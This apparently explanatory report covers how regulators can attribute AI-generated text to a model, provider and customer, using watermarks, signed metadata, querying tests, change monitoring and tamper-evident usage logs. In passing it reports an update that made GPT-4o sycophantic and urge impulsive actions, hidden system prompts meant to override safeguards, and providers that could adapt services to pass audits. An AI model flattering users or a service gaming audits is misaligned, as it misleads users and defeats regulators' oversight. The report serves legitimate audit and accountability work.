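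Embedding user identifiers in ordinary text also creates a privacy risk. *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking For Large Language Models* (2025) recommends anonymising or encrypting the embedded messages, and advises against relying on a watermark detection alone in high-stakes cases. If only the provider could decode the identifier, a regulator would still need the provider's help to identify the user.

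The same dependence arises with the detector, because finding a KGW mark requires the secret key. If the provider runs the detector, the regulator has to trust a company that may want to deny producing the text. If the regulator holds the key, it can run its own tests, but a leak would make the mark easier to remove or imitate. *PVMark* proposes a way for outsiders to verify a detection themselves. Until such a method is in common use, a regulator could submit the disputed text to the provider's detector alongside texts of known origin, without revealing which is which.

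### Forged and inherited marks

A genuine-looking watermark can appear in text that the provider's model did not generate. Tamim and Khan point out that someone may have forged the watermark, or that another model may have learned the pattern by training on watermarked outputs. A forger might want to discredit a company or draw attention away from the real source.

The z score does not measure the risk that a mark was forged or inherited. A score of 10 makes coincidence less likely than a score of 4.2 does, but a successful forgery could also score 10. If one in every 1,000 texts from other sources carried a forged or inherited mark, the likelihood ratio of a detection could not exceed 1,000, however high z was. The true proportion is hard to estimate and would presumably be higher in cases where someone had a lot to gain from misleading the regulator.

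Song and Shahabi describe a defence that uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a private key can create but others can check. The software signs each block of text and hides the signature in the next block. Even someone with full access to the detector can't attach a valid signature to a new block. But changing anything in the signed block makes the check fail, so the mark is very easy to destroy. They think a signature could feasibly survive small edits, but leave building one to others.

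### Signed metadata

Metadata is information attached to a file, separate from its words or pixels. To sign it, software computes a hash of the content and uses a private key to sign the hash together with a statement of origin. Anyone with the matching public certificate can then check who signed the file and whether it has changed since.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) calls for signed metadata in file formats that support it. According to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, the only technology that meets the code's criteria is C2PA, an open standard for recording where a file came from.

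A valid signature is much stronger evidence than a watermark score. Accidental matches are practically impossible, and a forger would need to steal the private key or misuse the signing software. The metadata may also name the company and system, but signed metadata can still be wrong. For example, a badly configured app could sign a file that names a model it no longer uses.

The main weakness of signed metadata is that it is easy to lose. A screenshot is a new file without the original's metadata, and plain chat text can't carry any. The investigator would probably learn nothing from the metadata of the patient's screenshot, but the metadata of a PDF leaflet exported from the same app might identify the company behind it. Missing metadata is poor evidence that a text didn't come from AI, or from a particular provider.

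### Recognising a model's style

Investigators can also train a classifier on examples from several models and use it to identify which one a disputed text most resembles. This requires no key and no help from the provider. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (Mikros, 2025) reviews a study in which a classifier called CodeT5Authorship distinguished between closely related models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, with more than 97% accuracy.

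That study used computer programs, and its result may not apply to a short paragraph of medical advice. Mikros also describes a study of machine-generated text in 18 languages, in which classifiers performed worse when moved between language families and scripts. Tools for distinguishing AI writing from human writing have high false positive rates on writing by non-native English speakers, so a regulator using one could attribute a person's own words to a model.

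A classifier that has to choose between ten models will pick one of them even if the text came from an eleventh, so its accuracy on a fixed list of candidates can mislead. Fine-tuning or a system prompt can also change a model's style. The Commission's code treats this kind of detection, which needs no prior marking, as optional because it is not yet mature enough to meet the code's quality requirements.

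Style is probably most useful for choosing which models to test next by querying live services. If the pharmacy and the symptom checker give the model different instructions, searching for a standard disclaimer that appears in the screenshot may distinguish the two apps better than a classifier would.

### What the EU's marking code requires

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their outputs in a machine-readable way. A voluntary code, published on 10 June 2026, gives providers a way to show compliance. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to the European Commission. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. Text generated by one of those systems in November may therefore lawfully be unmarked.

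For attribution, the most relevant terms for signatories are these:

- **Files:** audio, images, video and text in formats such as PDF generally need both signed metadata and a watermark.
- **Plain text:** a chat reply needs only a watermark, and text shorter than 200 tokens is exempt.
- **Names:** the metadata must record whether the content is AI-generated or manipulated. The code encourages signatories to add the system's name, the provider's name and the time. The model's identifier and version are optional.
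- **Fingerprinting and logging:** both are optional, and neither is enough by itself.
- **Detectors:** regulators get free use without volume limits, even where a provider restricts its text detector to verified experts.
- **Results:** users can download a signed detection result with a hash of the content, the detector's identity and the time.

Outputs below the 200-token threshold, roughly 150 English words, are exempt from marking. Dangerous dosage advice can fit in two sentences, so the pharmacy's app could comply and still leave that advice unmarked. The exemption reflects the limits of current technology, and the code's drafters expect the threshold to fall as methods improve.

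Logging could help with these short texts. Under the code, logging means storing outputs word for word for later lookup, while fingerprinting means storing a compact description of each output that can still match after the output is altered. The first draft required both "where necessary", according to Freshfields, but the final version leaves the choice to the provider. Logging covers only outputs, and the code creates no general commitment to keep prompts. Operators and other users also get control over what the provider stores and for how long. These limits protect privacy, but they also mean that a regulator can't count on finding a logged output.

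The duty to mark falls on the provider of the AI system, which is sometimes the business that built the app. If that business adds its own mark, the mark could identify the business directly. However, the code encourages model providers to build watermarking into their models so that smaller businesses can comply more easily. If those businesses all rely on the model's watermark, their outputs will share one mark, and the regulator will again learn only who provided the model.

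An investigator may also have to try each provider's detector in turn, since signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. Each additional detector, like each additional key, raises the risk of a false match. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) notes that providers will at first rely on their own tests, as there is no common standard for judging the results. But the code requires providers to measure accuracy on content of different lengths, so a regulator with a 250-token text can ask for the false positive rate at about that length before treating a match as evidence.

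## Identifying the model by querying the live service

If the disputed text carries no usable mark, an investigator can send prompts to the services that might have produced it and study the answers. This can help the investigator work out which model a service is running now and whether it was running the same model on the day of the harm.

Tests for either question need a batch of answers, so they can identify the model behind a service but can't trace a single text to its source. In the dosage example, querying the pharmacy's app might show which model it runs. But the symptom checker runs the same model, so the investigator would still need other evidence that the screenshot came from the pharmacy's app.

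Asking a model its name is the obvious first step, but the answer is unreliable. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) found that few models could give their name or origin, and only one gave its exact version. Several named a competitor's product. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, for example, answered that it was GPT-4. Models usually make this mistake because their developers trained them on another model's outputs. An operator can also use the system prompt to give the model a different name, perhaps to match the app's brand.

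### Comparing two batches of answers

A more reliable approach is to compare the service's answers with those of a candidate model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced this as a two-sample test, a statistical check on whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. The steps are:

1. Collect several answers to each of a set of prompts, both from the service and from a trusted reference for the candidate model, using the same decoding settings.
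2. Compare pairs of answers to the same prompt with a string kernel, a formula that scores how similar two texts are. The kernel here counts the positions at which both answers have the same token.
3. Combine the scores into a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).
4. Shuffle the answers between the two batches at random, recalculate the distance, and repeat many times. If the shuffled distances are rarely as large as the real one, the two batches probably come from different distributions.

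The distance is

MMD = (average similarity within the service's batch) + (average similarity within the reference batch) − 2 × (average similarity between the batches)

Suppose two answers from the same batch match at 20 of 50 positions on average. If answers from different batches also match at 20 positions, the distance is 20 + 20 − 40 = 0. If they match at only 14, the distance is 20 + 20 − 28 = 12.

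Gao and colleagues first ran simulations in which they knew whether the models differed. They compared open models with altered copies, some watermarked and some quantised (stored at lower numerical precision to save memory). With 25 prompts, about ten answers per prompt and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test's median power, or probability of detecting a real difference, was 77.4%.

At those rates, a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 15 in favour of a difference, while a pass has a ratio of only about 4 in favour of a match. The test is therefore better at ruling candidates out than at showing that a service runs a particular model, which is what an investigator usually wants to show. When Gao and colleagues compared 13 different models, they detected every swap with 100% power except within the Llama family, where power fell to about 75% for some pairs.

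They then audited 31 endpoints, the addresses at which nine companies were serving Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven of the endpoints gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. The researchers used a false-alarm rate of 1% per endpoint, stricter than the 5% in the simulations, and divided it between the sets of prompts when they used more than one. At that rate, chance would produce about 0.3 false flags across the 31 endpoints, so it cannot explain 11.

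A flag still doesn't show that a company swapped the model, because the company may instead have quantised it, added a watermark or implemented a setting incorrectly. The size of the distance isn't enough to tell which happened. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model, were about equally far from Meta's weights.

The test also assumes that the investigator can reproduce the service's settings and instructions. The pharmacy's system prompt would change the app's answers, so the app could fail the test even if it runs the model the investigator suspects. The test is therefore most useful when the investigator can query a model directly, or after an operator has handed over the system prompt.

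### Fingerprinting an app with crafted prompts

LLMmap is designed to identify the model behind an app whose instructions and settings are unknown. It uses eight prompts that tend to draw different answers from different models, but similar answers from the same model under different system prompts. Pasquini and colleagues chose the prompts from a pool that included questions about a model's creator and training, ethical questions, requests that models normally refuse, and text that mixes languages. A small classifier then matches the eight answers to a known model.

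The researchers trained the classifier on 42 model versions running in simulated apps, with varied system prompts, temperatures and document retrieval. It identified the right version 95.3% of the time in set-ups left out of the training, and about 90% of the time using only the first three prompts.

The method works on closed models because it needs neither weights nor log-probabilities, but it requires a library of answers from known models, which someone must keep up to date. A second version lets investigators add a model to the library without retraining the classifier, and was about 81% accurate on models added this way. A separate check for whether the library lacks the real source was right about 82% of the time.

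LLMmap's errors also cluster among related models, which its average accuracy doesn't show. At that average accuracy, if errors were spread evenly over the other 41 versions, a match would have a likelihood ratio of about 830 against any one alternative. But LLMmap identified Llama-3-70B-Instruct only about 85% of the time, mainly because it confused the model with fine-tuned versions such as Abacus.AI's Smaug. If all those errors went to Smaug, a "Smaug" result would favour Smaug over the original by only about 6 to 1. An investigator might therefore struggle to tell whether the healthcare app was running its own fine-tuned copy or the provider's original.

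### Tests that use the candidate's weights

An investigator who has a copy of the candidate model can learn more from each answer. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) use 100 ordinary user prompts, and for each one they collect one answer from the service and 100 from a local copy of the model. They score every answer by how highly the local model ranks its tokens among the possible next tokens, then note where the service's score falls among the 100 local scores.

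If the service runs the same model with the same settings, its answer to each prompt is equally likely to rank anywhere among the local answers. Over 100 prompts, its ranks should then be spread evenly. If they bunch together, the service is probably running something different.

The test's power depends heavily on the size of the change. Zhu and colleagues averaged power over cases in which the share of answers from an altered model ranged from 0 to 100%. For Mistral-7B, average power was about 0.89 for a hidden system prompt meant to override the model's safeguards, 0.59 for a 4-bit quantised version, and 0.05 for an 8-bit version, which keeps more of the original precision.

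Their tests on live services also revealed a false alarm in the MMD method. It flagged Mistral on Hugging Face's service in every trial because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. When the researchers restored the space, the method flagged Mistral in only 21% of trials. An investigator should read the raw answers before treating a statistical difference as a finding about the model.

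A harder problem is that honest companies run the same model in different ways. They choose different temperatures, discourage repetition to different degrees or add a default system prompt, often without documenting it. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that tries to allow for these differences. The method looks for partial substitution, in which a company sends some requests to a cheaper model. This matters for attribution because a disputed answer could have come from either model.

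API-TAIL first scores each answer with

z(T) = Σ(s_t − H_t) / √(Σσ_t²)

Here s_t is the surprisal of token t, its negative log-probability under the claimed model at temperature T. H_t is the model's average surprisal at that point, and σ_t² is its variance. A typical answer from the claimed model scores near zero, and an answer full of words the model would rarely choose scores much higher.

The investigator then finds the temperature that brings the total of the scores closest to zero. This corrects for differences that affect the whole batch, such as an undisclosed temperature setting. Answers from a substitute model should still stand out, so the investigator finally counts the answers that score above 3. The threshold for a flag comes from running the claimed model locally in 16 to 19 legitimate set-ups and allowing for the set-up that produces the most high scores.

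Mei and colleagues tested the method on 26 endpoints that they classed as honest based on documentation and a short check. No endpoint had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. They then tried 16 combinations of model, substitute and type of request, in which the substitute wrote 10% of the answers. With 200 requests, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 combinations. Adapted versions of the MMD and rank-based tests never detected it in the two settings where the researchers compared them directly with this method. An audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes of computing on one graphics processor.

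The three weakest results came from tests in which Qwen3.6-27B was substituted for its successor, Qwen3.8-27B. Power to detect the substitution was 0.33 and 0.42 on short answers. On longer answers, it was zero when the older model came from its developer's own platform, and reached only 0.07 even with 25% substitution. This is a serious gap for attribution, where the difficulty is often in distinguishing two releases of the same model.

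API-TAIL also flagged an endpoint whose host openly adds its own system prompt, in 79% of short-answer audits and 99% of longer ones. The pharmacy's app would probably fail for the same reason. The methods differ in what they require:

| Method | Candidate's weights | Log-probabilities from the service | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing (Gao and colleagues) | Not if trusted reference answers exist | No | Several answers per prompt and matching settings |
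| LLMmap (Pasquini and colleagues) | No | No | A library of known models' answers |
| Rank-based test (Zhu and colleagues) | Yes | No | Matching settings |
| API-TAIL (Mei and colleagues) | Yes | No | A range of legitimate set-ups for calibration |

The rank-based test and API-TAIL do their calculations on the investigator's own copy of the model, so the service only has to return text. An outsider who lacks a closed model's weights can use LLMmap, or model equality testing with answers from the provider's official service as the reference. The second option can show whether a reseller's version matches the official one, but it relies on the provider being honest about which model it serves.

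### Whether the model has changed since the harm

Even a perfect identification applies only to the day of the test. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o in ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On 28 April, OpenAI began returning users to an earlier version. The model was called GPT-4o throughout. Willison (2025) notes that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had gone through five major updates since its launch.

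Suppose someone complained on 5 May about advice that ChatGPT gave on 26 April. An investigator who queried GPT-4o on 5 May would have reached a different version from the one that gave the advice. The name would match the complaint, and tests might correctly identify the model as GPT-4o. But if the harmful answer didn't reappear, that would be little evidence about the version the user had encountered.

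A more precise identifier from the provider might solve this problem. OpenAI has offered one called system_fingerprint, a short code returned with each answer that is supposed to identify the configuration behind it. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 readings of this code between 11 March and 10 May 2026, 11,600 for each of six model names. Four of the names included a date, which is supposed to mean that the name always refers to the same version.

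The researchers sent identical requests in sets of 100. They kept the prompt, seed and account the same and set the temperature to zero, so any variation in the code should have come from OpenAI.

| Model and date in its name | Share of the most common code | Different codes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | 18.8% | 37 |
| GPT-4o, 20 November 2024 | 14.8% | 77 |
| GPT-4o, 6 August 2024 | 10.2% | 129 |
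| GPT-4o, undated | 10.4% | 137 |
| GPT-4.1, 14 April 2025 | 8.4% | 163 |
| GPT-4.1, undated | 7.2% | 223 |

Requests to even the most stable model name returned 37 different codes. Two of those requests picked at random would have the same code at most 18.8% of the time, so a mismatch between the code from the day of the harm and today's code is very weak evidence that the model has changed.

Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that the field cannot tie a model name to one stable configuration, even when the name includes a date. But a configuration includes hardware and serving software as well as weights, and OpenAI doesn't publicly explain exactly what the code represents. Many of the 223 codes for GPT-4.1 could therefore belong to the same weights running on different machines, so the results don't show that OpenAI was changing the weights. The main problem for attribution is that an investigator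 can't use the code to tell a routine hardware change from a new model.

A saved code may still help an investigator distinguish some versions, if they have a collection of codes from the same period. The May and November 2024 versions of GPT-4o shared no codes with any other name in the study. The undated name gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 codes with the August 2024 version, which is consistent with OpenAI's documentation that the undated name pointed to that version. But OpenAI now marks the field that contains these codes as deprecated, and its newer interface for developers doesn't include it.

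### Monitoring for changes from outside

A regulator can also watch for changes without relying on the provider's labels. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the prompt "x", ask for one token, and record the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. These fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the researchers repeat the request and compare averages from different times. They use the same kind of shuffling test as Gao and colleagues to judge whether a difference is larger than the usual fluctuation.

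In experiments on five open models, the method could detect changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning, although changes made with LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning, were harder to detect. The researchers checked 189 live endpoints from ten companies every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks cost about $0.14 per endpoint per year, so a regulator could monitor 1,000 similarly priced endpoints for about $140 a year in fees.

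The investigator needs no copy of the model, but the service must return log-probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosting companies, returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) offers an alternative, B3IT, that needs only output tokens. It searches for prompts where even a tiny change to the model greatly changes the distribution of answers, then sends those prompts repeatedly. In tests on small model changes, B3IT performed about as well as methods that use log-probabilities and cost one-thirtieth as much as the next best text-only method.

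Either method needs readings from before the harm, which an investigator who starts after a complaint can't recreate. Regulators would therefore have to monitor important services continuously or find someone who already does. If the readings show no change between the harm and the test, the investigator has good reason to treat today's model as the one running then. If they show a change, today's answers are much weaker evidence about the past.

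Detecting a change doesn't identify its cause, which could be new weights, different hardware or an edited system prompt. Chauvin and colleagues cite three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached users of Grok on X. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Monitoring might help date such a change, but identifying who made it would require the company's internal records.

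### Subtle substitution and special treatment

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that software-only tests did not reliably detect subtle model substitution. Classifiers that tried to distinguish a model's text from that of its quantised version were right about half the time, no better than guessing. When 20% of answers came from a quantised version, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test flagged the service about 5% of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate. Exact comparison also failed, because even with random sampling switched off, none of the live services' answers to 100 prompts exactly matched those from local copies of the same models.

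API-TAIL's later results suggest this conclusion is too pessimistic about detecting substitution by a different model. It still seems right for quantised copies, since endpoints serving heavily quantised versions nearly always passed API-TAIL on short answers. Missing a quantised copy won't usually lead an investigator to the wrong provider, but it could hide the cause of the harm if the company hosting the model degraded its answers by compressing it.

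Cai and colleagues found that log-probabilities are the strongest signal available to software-only tests. But an investigator can only use them to check a claimed model if the service returns them and a reference copy of the model is available for comparison. Even then, small differences in hardware and software add noise.

A provider may also treat an auditor's queries differently from those of ordinary customers. Ristea and Mavroudis argue that no test based on queries can prove a model's identity if the provider has adapted its service to that test. If a dishonest provider would pass as often as an honest one, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives no evidence that the provider is honest. A failed test is still more informative than a pass, because a provider has little reason to make its own service look like the wrong model.

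Investigators can reduce this risk by using ordinary prompts and keeping some of them unpublished. The Commission's power to have logging of its access disabled may also help. For evidence that holds up even if the provider is determined to mislead, both Cai and colleagues and Ristea and Mavroudis point to hardware-backed attestation, which works only if the provider agrees to install it.

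## Linking an output to a customer through usage logs

An investigator can identify the model behind a service by querying it, but needs a usage log to identify the customer who received a particular output. A genuine log entry is usually the best evidence available about a single past output, but someone must have recorded it, kept it until the investigator asked for it, and left it unaltered.

### What a log entry should contain

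A log needs nine fields to support attribution:

| Field | What an investigator learns from it |
|---|---|
| Request | What the model received, including earlier messages and retrieved documents |
| Answer | The exact text, for comparison with the complaint |
| Account | The customer to which the request belongs |
| Key | The credential used, which may separate one app or team from another within an account |
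| Time | When the request arrived, which also helps match entries in two companies' logs |
| Model version | The exact version, not just the product name |
| Settings | The temperature, top-p, seed and similar values |
| System prompt | The operator's standing instructions at that moment |
| Tool calls | Searches, database lookups and other actions, with their results |

The answer field can also help to clear a company, by showing that someone altered the dose in a forwarded screenshot.

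To find out whose choice caused an output, investigators need records of decisions as well as requests. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage to a customer. The bank needs to know which fine-tuned version was serving that customer, which prompt templates and settings were active, who approved the deployment, and whether anyone applied an emergency fix. Many organisations scatter this information across configuration files, software build logs and email threads.

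Keeping the fields separate also makes a log easier to search. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested this on artificial records of AI agents' actions. When they searched by field for cases where one agent had delegated work to another, every result was relevant, compared with about 8% in a plain text search. When they searched for decisions by safety checks, about 1% of the plain text results were relevant.

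### What the provider and the operator can each show

The provider and the operator usually keep separate logs of the same exchange, and the two logs answer different questions.

| Question | Provider's log | Operator's log |
|---|---|---|
| Which model and version? | Yes, normally the exact version | Often only the model name that the operator requested |
| Which operator? | Yes for direct customers; otherwise perhaps only a reseller | Yes, but the investigator must already suspect this operator |
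| Which account asked? | The operator's account and key | The user's account, if the app has logins |
| Whose choice caused it? | The instructions, settings and prompt as the model received them | Who wrote or changed the instructions, if the operator records this |

Neither log can show whether the cause lies in the model's original training.

When nobody knows which app produced a text, the provider's log is the better place to start because one search covers all the provider's direct customers. In the dosage example, a match might lead to the pharmacy's account. The pharmacy's own log could then lead to the patient's account and to the employee who last edited the system prompt.

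If the pharmacy and the symptom checker's operator are the only suspects, each can search its own log for the text, and the investigator may not need the provider's. But an operator that finds the text has an obvious reason not to report it, so the provider's log is still a useful check. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that outsiders have no standard procedure for obtaining evidence from a provider.

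### Searching for a disputed text

The investigator transcribes the screenshot and picks out a distinctive passage, such as the sentence with the drug and the dose. The company's engineers search for that passage within the likely dates, ignoring differences in spacing and punctuation. If they find nothing, they can search for near matches, which catches transcription errors and small edits but also returns more irrelevant entries. If the log holds only a hash of each answer, neither search works, and the investigator would need the complete answer, character for character.

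Engineers should search requests and answers separately. A worried relative might paste the advice into a chatbot to ask whether it is safe, and the same words would then appear in a request from an unrelated account.

Short passages can also match by chance. A rough estimate of the number of chance matches is

expected chance matches = N × 2^(−nh)

Here N is the number of stored answers, n is the passage's length in tokens, and h is the average surprisal per token in bits. When h is 1, each token is on average as hard to predict as a coin toss, so a passage of n tokens has a probability of 1 in 2^n.

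Suppose a provider stores 2^33 answers, or about 8.6 billion, and h is 1:

| Length of passage | Expected chance matches |
|---|---|
| 20 tokens (about 15 words) | 2^13, or about 8,000 |
| 33 tokens (about 25 words) | 1 |
| 60 tokens (about 45 words) | 2^(−27), or about 1 in 134 million |

The formula counts one possible match per stored answer. If the passage could begin at any of 512 positions in each answer, the expected number of accidental matches is 512 times higher. A 60-token passage would still have only about a 1 in 260,000 chance of an accidental match, but the expected number for a 33-token passage would be about 512.

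Knowing the date and the app greatly reduces the number of chance matches. If the pharmacy's app gave 10,000 answers that day, the expected number of chance matches for a 20-token passage is only about 0.01 under the basic formula. A date on a screenshot can therefore help more than several extra lines of text.

The formula also assumes that the stored answers are independent of one another and of the disputed text, which is often untrue. Operators add the same disclaimer to thousands of answers, so even a long passage such as "ask your doctor or pharmacist before taking this medicine" may appear in a large share of them. Many people also ask the same question. If 5,000 patients ask how much ibuprofen they can take and 2% get the same wording, the log will contain 100 identical answers.

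If those copies all belong to the pharmacy, the investigator has still found the operator. If some belong to the symptom checker, the match doesn't show which of the two produced the output, and the investigator also needs the time of the output or the rest of the conversation. It is safer to leave out disclaimers and standard phrases when counting n, and to ask how many entries match instead of stopping at the first.

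### What providers keep and for how long

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, surveyed four vendors' tools for governing AI models in use, based on documentation saved on 22 May 2026. One of the survey's 20 mechanisms, M5, is the ability to identify an API customer and trace its requests. All four vendors offer some form of it, so Ansari rates it "currently deployable", which means only that the technology is in commercial use. Across 12 combinations of adversary and capability, Ansari judged the mechanism adequate in two, partial in two, inadequate in two and not applicable in six. Ansari searched the vendors' pages by keyword instead of reading them in full, so the vendors' current terms are a better guide to what they offer.

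| Provider | How long it keeps prompts and answers sent through its API | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to 30 days, in abuse-monitoring logs | Longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm; approved customers can have their content left out |
| Anthropic | Deletes within 30 days; requires 30 days' retention for its most capable models | Up to two years for flagged content; zero retention for some customers |
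| Google Vertex AI (May 2026) | 90 days for prompts in standard abuse monitoring; 60 days for certain models | Some customers are exempt or can opt out |

OpenAI's current documentation matches what Ansari found. Some OpenAI services also store content for their own purposes. The Responses API keeps answers for at least 30 days by default, and the Conversations API keeps them until the customer deletes them.

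Anthropic's terms have changed since Ansari's survey. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic has required 30 days' retention for Mythos-class models since 9 June 2026, including for most customers that previously had no retention. Anthropic says it does this because some misuse, such as an attacker trying hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, becomes visible only across many requests.

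Two of Anthropic's pages differ on how long it keeps data from its other models. *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the standard rule as deletion within 30 days, while *API and data retention* describes conversation content as not retained by default, except for the most capable models. A regulator should therefore ask what the company stored for the particular account and model, instead of relying on a published policy.

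According to Ansari, Google's 90-day figure applies to prompts that Google keeps when an automated classifier flags suspicious activity, so they aren't a complete record. Google's separate Data Access audit logs are off by default, and each customer decides whether to turn them on.

A 30-day limit on log retention leaves a regulator little time. If a patient complains ten days after the output and the regulator takes two weeks to identify the provider, only six days remain to have the log entry preserved.

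Under a zero-retention contract, the provider may never have stored the log entry. Under Anthropic's standard version, the company doesn't store prompts or answers after returning the response, but it keeps the results of its safety classifiers and may keep flagged conversations for up to two years. OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material. These exceptions exist to catch misuse, so they probably wouldn't preserve an ordinary medical question that got a dangerous answer.

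OpenAI's data storage rules make its abuse logs more likely to lack content from European customers. A customer that wants its content stored in Europe needs one of four special retention arrangements. Two of these, zero retention and "modified abuse monitoring", exclude nearly all customer content from the logs. A European pharmacy that uses either one to protect patients' data may therefore leave a regulator with less evidence at OpenAI.

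Some evidence remains available under a zero-retention contract. OpenAI treats account details, usage statistics and billing information as separate from customer content. These records might show that the pharmacy's account was active that afternoon, but not what the model wrote. The pharmacy may also have kept its own copy of the output.

Missing log entries weaken the evidence from a failed search. Suppose a provider logs 75% of its traffic and its search never misses a stored text. If the provider was the source, the search would find nothing 25% of the time. If it wasn't, the search would almost always find nothing. A failed search is therefore only about four times as likely if the text came from another source. If the provider has already deleted everything from the relevant dates, a failed search is no evidence either way.

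When a business runs a model on its own servers, the provider has no log. If the healthcare app hosts its fine-tuned copy, the investigator depends entirely on what the app's software recorded. Ansari's evidence doesn't cover self-hosted models, which Ansari considers largely beyond the reach of controls that work through commercial platforms.

### Checking whether anyone has changed the log

A company that fears a fine might edit or delete an awkward entry before handing over its log. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe how to build one for AI agents, and the same method works for ordinary requests:

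1. The software writes an entry and includes the hash of the previous entry.
2. It computes a hash of the new entry and includes that in the next one, so each entry depends on all those before it.
3. Every so often, it combines the hashes of a batch of entries into a single hash, called a Merkle root.
4. It combines that root with the result for the previous batch and publishes the new result somewhere outside the company's control.

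The fourth step can be written as

R_t = H(M_t ∥ R_(t−1))

where M_t is the Merkle root of batch t, R_t is the published value, H is the hash function, and ∥ means joining two pieces of data.

If the provider changes the account name in entry 500 of 1,000, the hash of that entry no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. The provider could recalculate every hash from entry 501 onwards to make the chain consistent again, but the new hashes would not match those already published. The published hashes are therefore essential, because a provider that holds the only copy of a chain could otherwise rebuild it undetected.

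In tests, the full system detected every edit, deletion and reordering, and every attempt to show different histories to different people, with no false alarms. It added about 48 microseconds per event. Publishing the values on a public blockchain cost $2.30 per 100,000 events. A regulator could also receive these values directly, which would be simpler if all parties trusted the regulator to keep them.

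The design can also protect other customers' privacy. A company can prove that one entry belongs to a batch of 1,024 by providing only that entry and ten hashes. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so an operator can unlock three events for an auditor without revealing the rest.

However, a hash chain covers only what the software wrote. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. If the pharmacy's app sends some requests around the logging software, those requests will be missing from the log, but the chain will still be intact. The chain also can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. Once someone controls the computer, they can record false entries that will pass every check.

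To check for missing entries in a customer's log, an investigator needs a second record kept by someone else, such as the provider's bill. If the provider charged a pharmacy for 10,000 requests in a day but the pharmacy's log has only 9,400, the pharmacy needs to explain the other 600.

### Logging duties in the AI Act

The AI Act has three main rules about logs, all for high-risk systems:

- **Article 12** requires that a system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring the system in use.
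- **Article 19** requires the system's provider to keep these logs for at least six months.
- **Article 26** requires deployers to do the same.

Both retention duties cover only logs under the company's control, and other laws, particularly data protection law, can change the six-month minimum. The Digital Omnibus postponed the three articles along with other high-risk duties, so they apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Until then, regulators mostly depend on other laws or on what companies choose to keep.

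Six months of logs would be much better than 30 days. But Article 12 doesn't generally require a log to contain the prompt, the answer or the model version. Its only detailed list is for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Ojewale and colleagues say Article 12 is meant to let regulators verify that a system operated as intended. A company might be able to serve that purpose with a log of errors and warnings, which would be useless for finding one sentence of dosage advice.

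The articles also apply to AI systems, not to general-purpose models as such. A provider that only rents out its model doesn't take on these duties when a customer builds a high-risk application with it. The symptom checker may well count as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs outside certification. The pharmacy's app might not if it mainly answers questions about opening hours and products.

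### The court orders over ChatGPT logs

*The New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement in New York and want ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how it used their articles. The case shows that a court can compel a provider to keep and hand over a very large number of logs, but also that logs produced for one purpose may not suit another.

In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused the publishers' request for wholesale preservation, but asked OpenAI whether it could separate or anonymise chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI cited its users' wishes and "numerous privacy laws and regulations". By May it had not told the court whether it would preserve these chats without an order. Wang's order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025) then directed the company to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would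 otherwise delete, even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

The order applied only from then on. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* describes how the company fought the demand to keep chats indefinitely and eventually gave users back control over deleting their chats.

The next dispute was about which logs OpenAI had to hand over. According to OpenAI, the *Times* first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The court ordered OpenAI to produce a sample of 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes a random sample of conversations from December 2022 to November 2024 that excluded business and API customers.

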